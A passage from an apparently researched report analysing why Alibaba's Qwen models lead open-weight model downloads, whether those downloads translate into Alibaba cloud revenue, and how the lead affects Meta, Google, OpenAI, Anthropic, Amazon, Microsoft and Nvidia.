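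OpenAI did much better with two models. It released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and by 23 May 2026 they had 68.3 million and 37.8 million downloads, about 106 million in total. Each ranked first in its size class. Mistral, which had published open models since 2023, had reached only 124 million with its entire catalogue by January. Hundreds of millions of people already knew ChatGPT, an advantage few companies could copy. Even so, the combined downloads of OpenAI's two models are far below Qwen's total and slightly below those of Qwen3-0.6B alone.

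DeepSeek succeeded with large models. It had 47% of the tracked downloads of models above 250 billion parameters, while Qwen had 44% of those below 10 billion. But few people download models that large. The ten models in the largest class had 119 million downloads combined, fewer than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct alone. Even with all of those downloads, DeepSeek would still have been far behind. A company can therefore build a large following without a range of models, but it can't lead the overall count with large models alone.

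Google shows the limits of the argument from the other side. Gemma comes in several small sizes and has Google's name behind it, yet Qwen is well ahead. How far ahead depends on whom one counts:

- **People who run models on personal computers.** Qwen's GGUF files had about 39.6 million downloads a month, nearly twice as many as Gemma's and more than five times as many as Llama's, according to 华尔街见闻.
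- **Researchers.** *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models appear in scientific papers. Among papers that used only one family of models, open or closed, 22.0% used Qwen, 1.9% used Gemma and 0.7% used gpt-oss.

The figures for researchers are useful because automated tests can't inflate them. They also suggest that Qwen's range matters more for some purposes than for others. Researchers often need a base model, or several sizes of one design to see how a result changes with scale, and Alibaba supplies both. OpenAI's two models are popular but offer much less choice, which may be one reason so few of these papers use them. They were also only about a year old when the study came out in August 2026, and papers take months to write. But Gemma has been available since February 2024, so its low share needs another explanation.

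### How Qwen overtook Llama

The lead in open language models changed hands twice in about two years.

| Date | Releases | Change in adoption |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral 7B and Mixtral, both from 2023 | Mistral's share of new derivatives peaks at 57% |
| April to August 2024 | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 | Meta's share peaks at 44% |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen starts to take share from Meta and Mistral |
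| April and May 2025 | Qwen3 and Llama 4 | Qwen settles at 40% or more of new derivatives |
| September 2025 | | Qwen passes Llama in total downloads, 325.4 million to 323.7 million |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Qwen has 69% of new derivatives |

Lambert and Brand report that Qwen accounted for only 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 but was already the most popular starting point for them by June. However, they attribute most of that month's spike to spam.

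Alibaba had a wide range of models before it had a lead, so range alone probably doesn't explain the lead. It released Qwen1.5 in February 2024 in six sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but Meta's share of derivatives kept rising until August. Something about Qwen2.5 was different, and better quality is the most obvious explanation.

Llama 4 is better evidence that range matters. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, the same month that Alibaba released Qwen3 in eight sizes. The smaller Llama 4 had 109 billion parameters, too many to run on nearly any personal computer. A year later, none of the 16 Llama models in the top-ten lists came from Llama 4. People who wanted a small Llama were still downloading versions from 2024.

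Llama gained about 25 million downloads a month in the six months after Qwen passed it, and at least 24 million a month in the six months before. The second figure is a minimum, based on the 177 million downloads that all the American models Lambert and Brand track had between them in March 2025. Qwen gained about 103 million a month after it took the lead. So Meta didn't lose its existing users in large numbers. Total downloads were growing fast, and most of the growth went to Qwen.

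Part of Qwen's acceleration may come from suspicious download spikes, which Lambert and Brand removed only from the figures up to July 2025. This affects every model family, but probably Qwen most, because it has so many small models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers a longer period and shows that an earlier lead disappeared for reasons that had little to do with range. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads on the Hub, mostly for small models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* identifies the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that small teams could adapt for themselves, as the start of the American companies' decline. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from about 20% to more than half.

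The study measures how far a few companies dominate the market using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 0.5 when two companies split a market equally and 0.01 when a hundred do. On the Hub, it fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together took about 14% of downloads of models less than a year old. The three American companies lost their lead because people started to want different kinds of models, and offering more text classifiers wouldn't have prevented that.

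### Adoption after adjusting for size

The Relative Adoption Metric is a fairer test of individual Qwen models because it compares each one with the tenth-ranked model of its size at the same age. Lambert and Brand chose the tenth-ranked model because outliers easily distort averages. In the 1–5B class, one breakout success can raise the average to about ten times the median.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and gpt-oss-120b are nearly the same size, so they make a good pair. After 60 days, the tenth-ranked model in their class had about 476,000 downloads. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had 3.2 million and gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million:

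Qwen3.5-122B-A10B: 3,200,000 ÷ 476,000 ≈ 6.7

gpt-oss-120b: 6,500,000 ÷ 476,000 ≈ 13.7

OpenAI's model was ahead at every stage for which both have a score, as was Nvidia's Nemotron Super.

| Model | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.2 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 17.0 | 19.4 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 7.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
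| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The comparison probably favors Qwen. The metric compares models at the same age rather than on the same date, and Qwen3.5 came out about six months after OpenAI's gpt-oss, when people were downloading open models much more often. Gpt-oss also remained popular, with a score of 20.3 after 180 days.

Belonging to a large family did not give each model a decisive advantage, because Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did not beat models from companies with far fewer users. Still, four Qwen3.5 models in four size classes scored between 4.1 and 8.8 after 60 days, so each was far more popular than the tenth-ranked model of its size. Qwen's lead therefore doesn't come only from offering more models.

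The same figures allow a rough estimate of what range added to this generation. After 60 days the four models had these downloads:

| Model | Downloads after 60 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12.7 million |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.3 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 3.2 million |

Downloads of the four sizes add up to 26.4 million. If Alibaba had released only the most popular one, it would have had at least 12.7 million, and probably more, because some people who wanted another size would have settled for that one. The other three sizes therefore at most roughly doubled the total, which is substantial but too small to explain a lead of 4.9 to 1 over Google or 9 to 1 over Meta. This estimate doesn't count any downloads the 35B model may have gained because the full range let developers move to a larger or smaller model later.

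More recent scores follow the same pattern. On 26 August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.3-Flash. After a week they scored 4.1 and 4.9 respectively, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and competes in a different size class, so the scores show only that both did well for their size. Each new Qwen model is a strong contender, but other companies regularly match it.

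### Quality, licences and other explanations

Quality is the most serious rival explanation, and comparing downloads with OpenRouter usage can partly separate its effect from that of range. Customers who rent access to a model through OpenRouter don't need to fit it into their own computer's memory, so the choice of sizes matters less to them. If Qwen led simply because it had the best models, it should do about as well on OpenRouter as in downloads, but it does much worse. Its advantage is greatest among people who need a model that fits their computer's memory. This evidence favours range, but it isn't conclusive because OpenRouter's data leaves out Alibaba's direct customers.

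Llama 4's decline suggests that Qwen's range of models was not the only cause of its lead. Meta's share of tokens on OpenRouter also collapsed after Llama 4 came out, and a shortage of small models can't explain why people who rent models lost interest. Llama 4 probably lost users because of its quality as well as its size.

Quality for a given size seems to matter most, which combines the two explanations. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 45.6 on its intelligence index and GLM-5.3-Flash 46.2, according to Interconnects. Alibaba's model came within a point of its rival with about 40% of the parameters, which would matter a great deal to a developer with limited memory. By contrast, many people wanted to use Tencent's Hy4 preview, but very few could run it because it has 770 billion parameters. It reached first place on OpenRouter and handled 1.9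 trillion tokens a day, yet people downloaded it only 6,400 times, and it scored 0.06 after a week.

Hy4 also shows that a permissive licence isn't enough, because Tencent released it under Apache 2.0. Licences could explain some of Qwen's lead over American models. 华尔街见闻 reported that 29% of American models above 20 billion parameters in 2026 had an Apache or MIT licence, compared with 81% of Chinese ones. But DeepSeek and Zhipu have used the MIT licence, which is just as permissive, so licences can't explain why Qwen is ahead of them. A more permissive licence hasn't restored Meta's position so far either. 凤凰网科技 reported that Muse-Glimmer-30B, which Meta released under Apache 2.0 on 10 August 2026, had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, about the same size, had ten times as many after 60 days.

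Steady releases seem to explain Qwen's derivatives better than its downloads. Hugging Face found that interest in a new open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, and that developers who stop releasing models lose share quickly. That fits the figures for derivatives, since people who fine-tune models like to start from a recent one. But Qwen2.5 models still accounted for 53% of Qwen's downloads in the top-ten lists in May 2026, when Qwen2.5 was 20 months old. Although these figures are cumulative, which favours older models, older models also lead across the Hub when only 2026 downloads are counted. None of the 25 most downloaded models in the first seven months of the year came out in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022.

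Meta's retreat helped Qwen mainly by leaving new users without a recent small Llama. The retreat can't explain why those users chose Qwen over Gemma or Mistral, which both offered small models at the time. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, a month before Qwen3, and Lambert and Brand found that its adoption stayed flat relative to Qwen's.

Early support from toolmakers is the hardest explanation to test. People are more likely to download a new Qwen model if their software can run it on the day it is released, but toolmakers add support quickly because so many people already use Qwen. Each causes the other, and the download data don't include the dates when each tool began to support each model. Tool support also overlaps with the range of models. If programmers test their software with Qwen3-0.6B because it is tiny, its downloads go up and the software works well with Qwen from then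 on.

The effects of range, quality and frequent releases are hard to separate using Alibaba's record alone. Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 each brought better models in many sizes at once, so any jump in adoption could be due to the better models or to the choice of sizes. Comparisons with other companies are more informative. They make it likely that good small models in closely spaced sizes, including vision models, produced much of the download lead, and unlikely that the 460 entries or the largest models did.

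Qwen4 could provide a cleaner test, because Alibaba has so far released only one open-weight model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. It is the same size as the most popular of the four Qwen3.5 models. If it passes 12.7 million downloads within 60 days of its release while it is still the only open Qwen4 model, a new Qwen model doesn't need others of its own generation to succeed.

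## Whether free downloads bring Alibaba paying cloud customers

A download of Qwen brings in no money by itself, as Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba’s AI strategy bears fruit with 3 billion downloads* pointed out in August 2026. The download lead makes money for Alibaba only if it helps sell something else, most obviously cloud computing. Alibaba's cloud sales are growing fast, but its disclosures suggest that the growth comes mainly from Chinese businesses that need computing power. Alibaba hasn't shown how many of its cloud customers started with a free model.

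### From a free model to a cloud bill

The commercial argument is that developers whose products outgrow a small free Qwen model will rent a larger one from Alibaba, along with storage and technical support. The company makes roughly this argument itself. In a summary of its results on 20 August, Alibaba (2026) wrote that Qwen's open-source strategy was "turning ecosystem adoption into cloud monetization opportunities". That is a careful claim from a company with an interest in it. It concerns the long run and promises opportunities, not sales, and the only numbers beside it are those for downloads and derivatives. (The summary gives the 3 billion downloads as a total "to date", which confirms that the figure is cumulative.)

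Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has put more weight on the quality of the models. In March 2026 he said that stronger hosted models would make the company's other products more attractive, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. His remark explains why Alibaba trains Qwen, but it doesn't explain why the company gives Qwen away, because a closed model could make those products just as attractive.

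The plan depends on several things at once, which a simple formula makes clear:

new cloud revenue = people who adopt Qwen × share who need to rent computing × share who rent it from Alibaba × average spending

Downloads help estimate only the first term. If any term is close to zero, so is the revenue. The formula should leave out customers who would have come to Alibaba anyway, such as a company that already stores its data there.

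Probably only a small share of downloaders need to rent computing power, because most Qwen downloads are of models that run on ordinary machines. About two-thirds of the Qwen downloads in Lambert and Brand's May 2026 lists were of models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. Even the larger Qwen3.8-27B needs only 17 GB of memory, according to Asia Tech Review, so some laptops can run it. Automated tests also inflate the download count without bringing in customers.

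Models above 50 billion parameters made up less than 4% of Qwen's downloads in the same lists, but a few thousand users of the largest models could be worth more to a cloud company than millions of people who run a small one on a laptop. The largest Qwen3.8 model takes up about 2.4 terabytes at 8 bits per weight, so almost anyone who wants to use it has to rent hardware or pay for a hosted version, and will keep paying for as long as their product runs.

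### Cloud results for the June and September quarters

Cloud computing is Alibaba's fastest-growing large business. The June figures below come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The September figures come from *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026), an account of the next set of results by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
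| Cloud revenue | 48.4 billion yuan ($7.1 billion) | 61.0 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion) |
| Growth over a year earlier | 45% | 53% |
| Growth in sales to outside customers | 45% | 64% |
| Revenue from AI-related products | 12.4 billion yuan | 17.9 billion yuan |
| Cloud operating profit, by Alibaba's own measure | 5.6 billion yuan | 8.8 billion yuan |
| Loss on AI labs and applications | 13.9 billion yuan | 10.5 billion yuan |
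| Capital spending, whole company | 67.7 billion yuan | 50.5 billion yuan |

Alibaba (2026) reported in March that its cloud revenue had grown by 36% in the December quarter of 2025. The comparison with later growth is slightly uneven, because Alibaba has since merged its chip unit, T-Head, into the cloud segment. Still, growth clearly sped up during the months when Qwen's downloads rose fastest.

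Much of the cloud revenue has nothing to do with Qwen. Wu said in November that AI-related products made up 49% of the recurring revenue from outside customers, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). That puts the recurring revenue at about 36.6 billion yuan:

17.9 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ 36.6 billion

The other 24 billion or so of the segment's 61 billion came from Alibaba's own businesses' use of its cloud and from sales of computing equipment. 陈 (2026), in *阿里最新财报*, explains that Alibaba excludes equipment sales from the recurring figure. That figure is mostly public cloud services and renewals of licences and software, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

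AI-related products are a broad category too. Alibaba said their growing adoption largely drove the 67% rise in recurring outside revenue, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. But a company that rents Alibaba's processors to train its own model may never use Qwen, and would need processors even if Qwen didn't exist. Wu named AI laboratories' demand for training and running models as one source of growth, and 饶 takes this to mean that other model developers are renting computing from Alibaba.

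A figure for Model Studio, where Alibaba sells Qwen by the token, would be much more useful. Wu came closest to giving one in May 2026, when he forecast that model and application services, including Model Studio, would pass 10 billion yuan in annualized recurring revenue in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year, according to Alibaba Cloud. Annualized revenue projects the current rate of sales over a full year, so 10 billion yuan means about 2.5 billion a quarter.

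If Alibaba met the June target exactly, these services brought in about a fifth as much as AI-related products and 5% as much as the whole cloud segment. The forecast also covers applications, so Model Studio's own revenue would have been lower. This suggests renting out computing earned Alibaba far more in the spring than selling access to Qwen did. Revenue of 30 billion yuan a year from these services would change that balance considerably.

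The forecast is hard to check because Alibaba's business update for the June quarter and Wu's opening remarks in November don't give Model Studio's number of customers or the number of tokens it handles. The update doesn't mention Model Studio at all. Wu said only that hosted models were helping to drive growth and that Model Studio had begun to run models on Chinese-made chips.

### The cost of the plan

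Free models have to bring in enough profit to pay for their training. Alibaba reports its model laboratories in the same segment as the Qwen consumer app and QwenWork, an AI agent for offices. That segment lost 24.4 billion yuan over the two quarters, while the cloud segment made a profit of 14.5 billion. In the September quarter, the cloud segment had revenue of 61 billion yuan and a profit margin of 14.5%. At that margin, it would have needed about 72 billion yuan in revenue to cover the other segment's loss for the quarter.

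The comparison overstates the cost of the open models, because Alibaba blamed the losses partly on the cost of answering questions in its free consumer app. Alibaba would also have to train most of these models for its own products even if it published none of them. Releasing a finished model's weights costs little. The larger cost is the business Alibaba may lose when other companies sell the same model.

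Alibaba also needs data centres to serve new customers. Its capital spending over the two quarters was 118 billion yuan, more than its 109 billion yuan in cloud revenue, although some of the spending went to other parts of the company. Wu reportedly expects to recover investment in AI computing within three years. His target for 2030 is $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers, with a profit margin above 20%. The recurring part of that revenue now runs at about $22 billion a year.

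The shortage of processors weakens the link between downloads and sales. Wu said that demand for computing would exceed supply for several years. When a data centre is full, a new customer who found Qwen through a free download either takes another customer's place or goes to another provider. The extra demand may raise Alibaba's prices, but it can't add much to the amount of computing the company sells.

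New American export rules are likely to make the shortage worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need a licence for advanced AI chips if they might supply computing to companies from China. 凤凰网 reported that Wu had lowered the target for cloud growth in 2027 to between 30% and 45%, and expected growth to return to more than 50% in 2028. The bank Mizuho saw the rule as a delay and thought scarcity could support Alibaba's prices and profit margins. None of these forecasts depended on how many people download Qwen.

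### Customers in China and downloads elsewhere

The customers Wu described in November were Chinese. He listed large state-owned companies and businesses in manufacturing, cars, robotics and biotechnology, and didn't mention Southeast Asia, Africa, open models or downloads. He would have had good reason to mention a surge in foreign customers if there had been one, though his remarks don't show that Alibaba has none.

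Alibaba's June announcement doesn't split cloud revenue by country or region, although it reports international e-commerce separately. The only market share it quotes is for China, where the research firm Omdia put Alibaba Cloud's share of the AI cloud market at 38.1% in 2025, the largest of any company. It gives no share for Southeast Asia or Africa, the two markets Bloomberg named.

A direct test of Bloomberg's claim would compare Alibaba's share of cloud revenue in those regions with the shares of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei, using an outside firm's measurements. Lists of data centres are a poor substitute because a half-empty building counts the same as a full one. Omdia's figure doesn't help either, because a company can lead in China, where American rivals are weak, and still be a minor supplier in Jakarta or Johannesburg.

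Rai also claims the reverse, that cloud sales strengthened the cycle behind Qwen's downloads. This is hard to believe because use through Model Studio adds nothing to the public download count, as the case of Lion Parcel showed. The Hub also supplied more than nine-tenths of the 3 billion downloads, while many people in China get their models from ModelScope. If most of Alibaba's cloud customers are Chinese, even a large increase in cloud sales would barely change the number of downloads on the Hub.

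The same mismatch is a problem for Alibaba's own argument. Its revenue seems to be growing mainly in China, while the downloads that made headlines come largely from the Hugging Face Hub, which serves the rest of the world. Free models might still help Alibaba win customers in China, where a state-owned manufacturer could test Qwen from ModelScope before signing a contract. But those sales would have little to do with the Hub's download figures or Qwen's lead over Google and Meta.

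### How other companies earn money from Qwen

Alibaba's licence lets competing cloud companies sell Qwen without paying Alibaba, and Amazon and Google both offered Qwen4-35B-A3B from the day it was released. Google therefore earns money even when a customer chooses Qwen over Google's own Gemma, as long as the customer runs it on Google's cloud.

These competitors don't have to recover the cost of training Qwen either. Alibaba's advantages are that it knows its models best, can offer them first and can sell the ones it keeps closed. Wu also argues that designing the chips and the models together will keep lowering Alibaba's costs. But Amazon's customers, like Alibaba's, find it convenient to stay with one supplier.

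Some customers choose an open model because they can move it to another provider. After Alibaba Cloud's 2025 conference, the research firm Forrester wrote that releasing Qwen openly made it easier for businesses to switch providers, and advised them to use open models for portability and cost control. Portability is a good reason to adopt Qwen, but it also makes users less dependent on Alibaba.

Chip makers may gain more directly from free downloads. Alibaba makes chips through its T-Head unit, and more than 650 outside customers had used T-Head's Zhenwu processors through Alibaba's cloud by the summer. But people who download Qwen to a home or work computer will usually run it on hardware from Nvidia, AMD or Apple, so outside Alibaba's data centres a better Qwen helps to sell those companies' products.

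### An example with one model

The effect on Alibaba's income depends on how much a customer uses the model. Suppose a company in Jakarta wants Qwen3.8-27B to write replies to its customers, and both Model Studio in Singapore and a US cloud offer the model for $1 per million tokens written. The company could instead rent a processor large enough to run the model for $3 an hour. These prices are round numbers for illustration.

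A rented processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle:

$3 × 730 hours = $2,190 a month

| Where the model runs | 100 million tokens a month | 10 billion tokens a month | What Alibaba receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Studio in Singapore | $100 | $10,000 | The full amount |
| A US cloud that hosts the same weights | $100 | $10,000 | Nothing |
| Processors rented from Alibaba Cloud | $2,190 | $4,380 | The full amount |
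| Processors rented from another company | $2,190 | $4,380 | Nothing |

At 100 million tokens a month, the hosted services are by far the cheapest, and Alibaba has to compete with the US cloud on price, quality and convenience. Renting a processor becomes cheaper at about 2.2 billion tokens a month, or an average of 830 tokens per second. AI Singapore measured about 70 tokens per second for one user with a Qwen-based model of the same size on an Nvidia H200. At that speed, the Jakarta company would need about a dozen replies in progress at all times to break even, and few small businesses are that busy.

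The table's cost for 10 billion tokens is based on two processors, each writing about 1,900 tokens per second across about 27 simultaneous replies. Each reply slows down as more share a processor, so the company might need a third processor, which would raise the cost to $6,570. That is still well below $10,000, though the company would also have to pay engineers to keep the system running.

Alibaba's largest potential customers thus have the strongest reason to stop paying by the token. Alibaba can keep their business by renting them processors, but it then competes with everyone else who owns suitable hardware, because Qwen runs equally well on their machines. With a closed model, customers would have to keep buying from Alibaba or a company it had licensed.

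### Evidence that downloaders become customers

The timing of Alibaba's growth doesn't show whether free downloads bring in paying cloud customers. Its revenue from AI-related products has at least doubled year over year for 13 quarters in a row, starting with the quarter that ended in September 2023. Qwen was new then and didn't pass Llama in total downloads until two years later. So Alibaba's AI sales were already growing this fast well before Qwen led in downloads, though from a much smaller base.

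The acceleration in 2026 fits Alibaba's argument better, because downloads and cloud growth rose together, but it fits other explanations equally well. Wu credits the spread of AI agents, which use far more computing than a simple chatbot. Their spread would have helped any cloud company with processors to rent. The case for Qwen would be stronger if similar cloud companies without a popular open model had grown more slowly over the same months.

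Individual customer cases offer little evidence that free downloads lead to cloud contracts. PRO-NET, the Malaysian car company, was already a cloud customer when it began using Model Studio. AI Singapore started with a free Qwen model, but neither it nor Alibaba has said that it later paid to use Alibaba's data centres.

Alibaba's plans for QwenWork also start with existing customers. In its June announcement, Alibaba described its cloud and DingTalk, its workplace messaging service, as a "natural gateway" to the many businesses that already use them. A future rise in QwenWork's sales would therefore be weak evidence for the value of free downloads.

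Qwen's reputation may bring in business that is hard to trace to downloads. Wu told investors that Apple would launch its AI features for Chinese users in December with Qwen built in, and presented this as recognition of Qwen's abilities. Apple could evaluate Qwen without free downloads, but years of use and testing by outside developers may have made it a safer choice. If so, the open models helped Alibaba win a very large partner even though Apple didn't start as a free user and then become a cloud customer.

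We don't know how many paying cloud customers first used Qwen as a free model, or how much they spend. Even a rough estimate would help, because a small change in the share of downloads that lead to paying customers would change the revenue a lot. Qwen averaged about 876 million Hub downloads per three months in early 2026. The table shows what those downloads would be worth if each new customer spent $10,000 a year, an invented amount, and compares the result with Alibaba's annualized AI revenue of about $10.7 billion.

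| Downloads needed to gain one customer | New customers | Yearly spending | Compared with AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 876 | $8.8 million | 0.08% |
| 100,000 | 8,760 | $88 million | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 87,600 | $876 million | 8% |

The downloads could add almost nothing to Alibaba's cloud business at the lowest rate of conversion to paying customers, or be one of its main sources of growth at the highest. Alibaba has published nothing that rules out either outcome.

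Alibaba is in a good position to find out because it runs both ModelScope and the cloud. It could check how many businesses had a ModelScope account before they began paying for the cloud, and ask new Model Studio customers whether they had already run Qwen themselves. Customers who came from the Hugging Face Hub would be harder to identify, but Hugging Face's paid logs would at least show in which countries people download Qwen, and Alibaba could see whether its cloud sales grow fastest there.

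## Whether the lead weakens US companies and can last

Downloading Qwen is free, but a business that does so may stop paying another provider. Which US company loses revenue depends on what the business would otherwise have used, and some US companies earn more when it chooses Qwen.

| Company | What a Qwen download could cost it | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Outside developers' work on its open models | Little |
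| Google | A Gemma user or a paying Gemini customer | Cloud revenue, if the customer runs Qwen there |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Token sales | Little |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Sales of the closed models they host | Rent for the processors that run Qwen |
| Nvidia | A user of its own Nemotron models | A chip sale |

### Meta and Google

Meta has lost a lot of ground to Qwen in downloads, but it has little revenue at stake because it makes nearly all its money from advertising and gives its open models away, as Alibaba does. It does lose free help from outside developers. When Llama was the usual starting point, they found its faults, wrote software for it and adapted it to new languages, and Meta could use much of that work. Developers now do more of this work for Qwen. The counts of derivative models are good evidence of the shift, but they don't measure how much the lost help was worth to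 Meta.

Google has more to lose because it also sells a closed model, Gemini. When a company replaces Gemini with Qwen, Google loses revenue, although it recovers some if the company runs Qwen on Google's cloud. Google loses no direct revenue when a developer picks Qwen over Gemma, since both are free.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most obvious reason to worry because they sell access to closed models. A programmer could instead run Qwen3.8-27B at home on a GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card. Nvidia measured the model at 131 tokens per second on that card, so it could write 10 million tokens in about 21 hours. At the Anthropic prices in 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, the same output would cost $50 from Haiku 4.5 and $500 from the most expensive model. Anthropic would probably lose closer to $50, because a cheap hosted model could do most of the work that a 27B model can.

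Many businesses now deliberately divide their work this way. In a June 2026 report that 龙 describes, UBS analysts found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. A common method is routing, in which software sends difficult requests to an expensive model and simple ones to a cheap model, sometimes a Chinese open one. In Nvidia's own tests, using its free routing program, NeMo Switchyard, for a set of tasks cost about a third as much as using Claude Opus 4.8 alone, with similar results.

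The American AI search company Perplexity uses a specially trained version of Qwen3.8-27B in its Portable Computer agent. The model runs on a small Nvidia machine and handles everyday tasks, and users can switch to a cloud model for complex ones. Work on the local model doesn't count towards the user's token limits. Perplexity is using Qwen for work that a closed model could have done.

However, most of the pressure on closed models seems to come from other Chinese developers. When 龙 listed the companies behind the six most popular models on OpenRouter, they were Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. The best price comparison in Hugging Face's autumn report, as 凤凰网科技 summarized it, also involves Zhipu. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Dividing the cost by the share solved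 gives the price of a success:

GLM-5.3: $3.99 ÷ 0.69 ≈ $5.78

Claude Fable 5: $13.41 ÷ 0.70 ≈ $19.16

OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore face cheap competition even if Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen.

Closed models keep a large advantage on some difficult tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. Most of the other open models scored below 10%. A laboratory that needs GPT-6 Astra's level of performance won't save money by switching to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

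Developers also add open models to closed ones as often as they replace closed models with open ones. In the survey Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, 50% of developers used both kinds, 29% used only open models, and 21% used only closed ones. Open models reached production, meaning use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap more to missing tools than to weak models, so it could narrow. These findings don't show that Qwen has reduced OpenAI's or Anthropic's sales. Their share of requests could fall and both companies could still grow, because overall AI use is rising quickly.

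### Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia

Amazon and Microsoft can profit from Qwen because they rent out the processors that run it. But Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. A customer who moves from a hosted OpenAI model to Qwen on Microsoft's cloud stays with Microsoft but probably spends less. Even so, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has reportedly warned businesses against depending on a single AI supplier.

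Smaller American companies sell Qwen too. Vercel, which hosts websites and AI applications, offers access to the open version of Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model. Open models of all kinds handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel's platform in June, according to 龙.

Alibaba has started to limit how much other companies can earn this way. Its licence for the largest Qwen3.8 model requires hosting services and coding assistants with more than $50 million in annual revenue to seek a separate agreement, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A large host such as Amazon would presumably have to negotiate. The smaller and far more popular models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition.

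Nvidia is the US company most likely to gain from Qwen. It had software ready for Qwen3.8-27B on the day of the release, and it advertised the model as a reason to buy its graphics cards. Its chips also dominate training. According to 凤凰网科技, 41.6% of the leading models on the Hub were trained on Nvidia hardware. About half have no public information about their training hardware, so Nvidia's share of those whose hardware is known is more than four-fifths. Its share of all leading models was 40.8% in June, so the popularity of Chinese models hasn't visibly reduced the use of Nvidia chips for training. Nvidia would be at risk if Chinese developers moved to Chinese chips and tuned their models for those chips first.

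### How Meta and Nvidia responded

Meta and Nvidia released competing open models one day apart in August 2026, just before the headlines about 3 billion downloads. Both models are close in size to Qwen3.8-27B.

| | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | Nvidia |
| Release date | 10 August 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
| Parameters | 30 billion, dense | 30 billion, mixture of experts |
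| Licence | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Main purpose | Private agents on personal computers | Fast, specialized agents |
| Downloads by the end of November | 1.25 million | 2.44 million |

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from a larger model, Muse, and intends it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants that handle private data, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). A 30B model would normally need about 55 GB of memory. Meta's engineers reduced this to less than 20 GB, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported, so the model fits on one good home graphics card. The Llama 4 models had left people with this kind of hardware without a recent option.

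Meta presented the release as a change of direction. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words on AI, and the company promised to open the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

Nvidia designed Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for the routine steps that make up most of an agent's work, such as checking a tool's output or formatting results. By Nvidia's measurements, it produces tokens up to four times as fast as similar open models and finishes tasks 30% sooner. Nvidia released the training data and recipes along with the weights, so researchers and cautious companies can inspect more than they can with Qwen. The security company CrowdStrike, the legal AI company Harvey and the code-review company CodeRabbit have worked with customized versions, according to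 Campus Technology's *Nvidia Releases Nemotron 3.5 Lightning Open AI Model* (2026).

Neither Nemotron 3.5 Lightning nor Muse Glimmer has come close to Qwen in downloads. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was downloaded 12.7 million times in its first 60 days, five times as many as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in about 111 days. These counts probably leave out copies on other accounts, but the gap would close only if most of the American models' users had downloaded those copies. Slow speed doesn't seem to explain Muse Glimmer's lower downloads. Nvidia reports more than 200 tokens per second for it on the same graphics card that runs Qwen3.8-27B at 131, though Nvidia may not have used the same settings. Even a good model of the right size, with a permissive licence and support from every major tool, can evidently have trouble drawing developers away from Qwen.

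### American models built on Chinese ones

Hugging Face's summer report found that most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 started from Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. American developers published few large models of their own to start from. The largest Chinese open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, Zhang reported in the Global Times, while the largest American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months.

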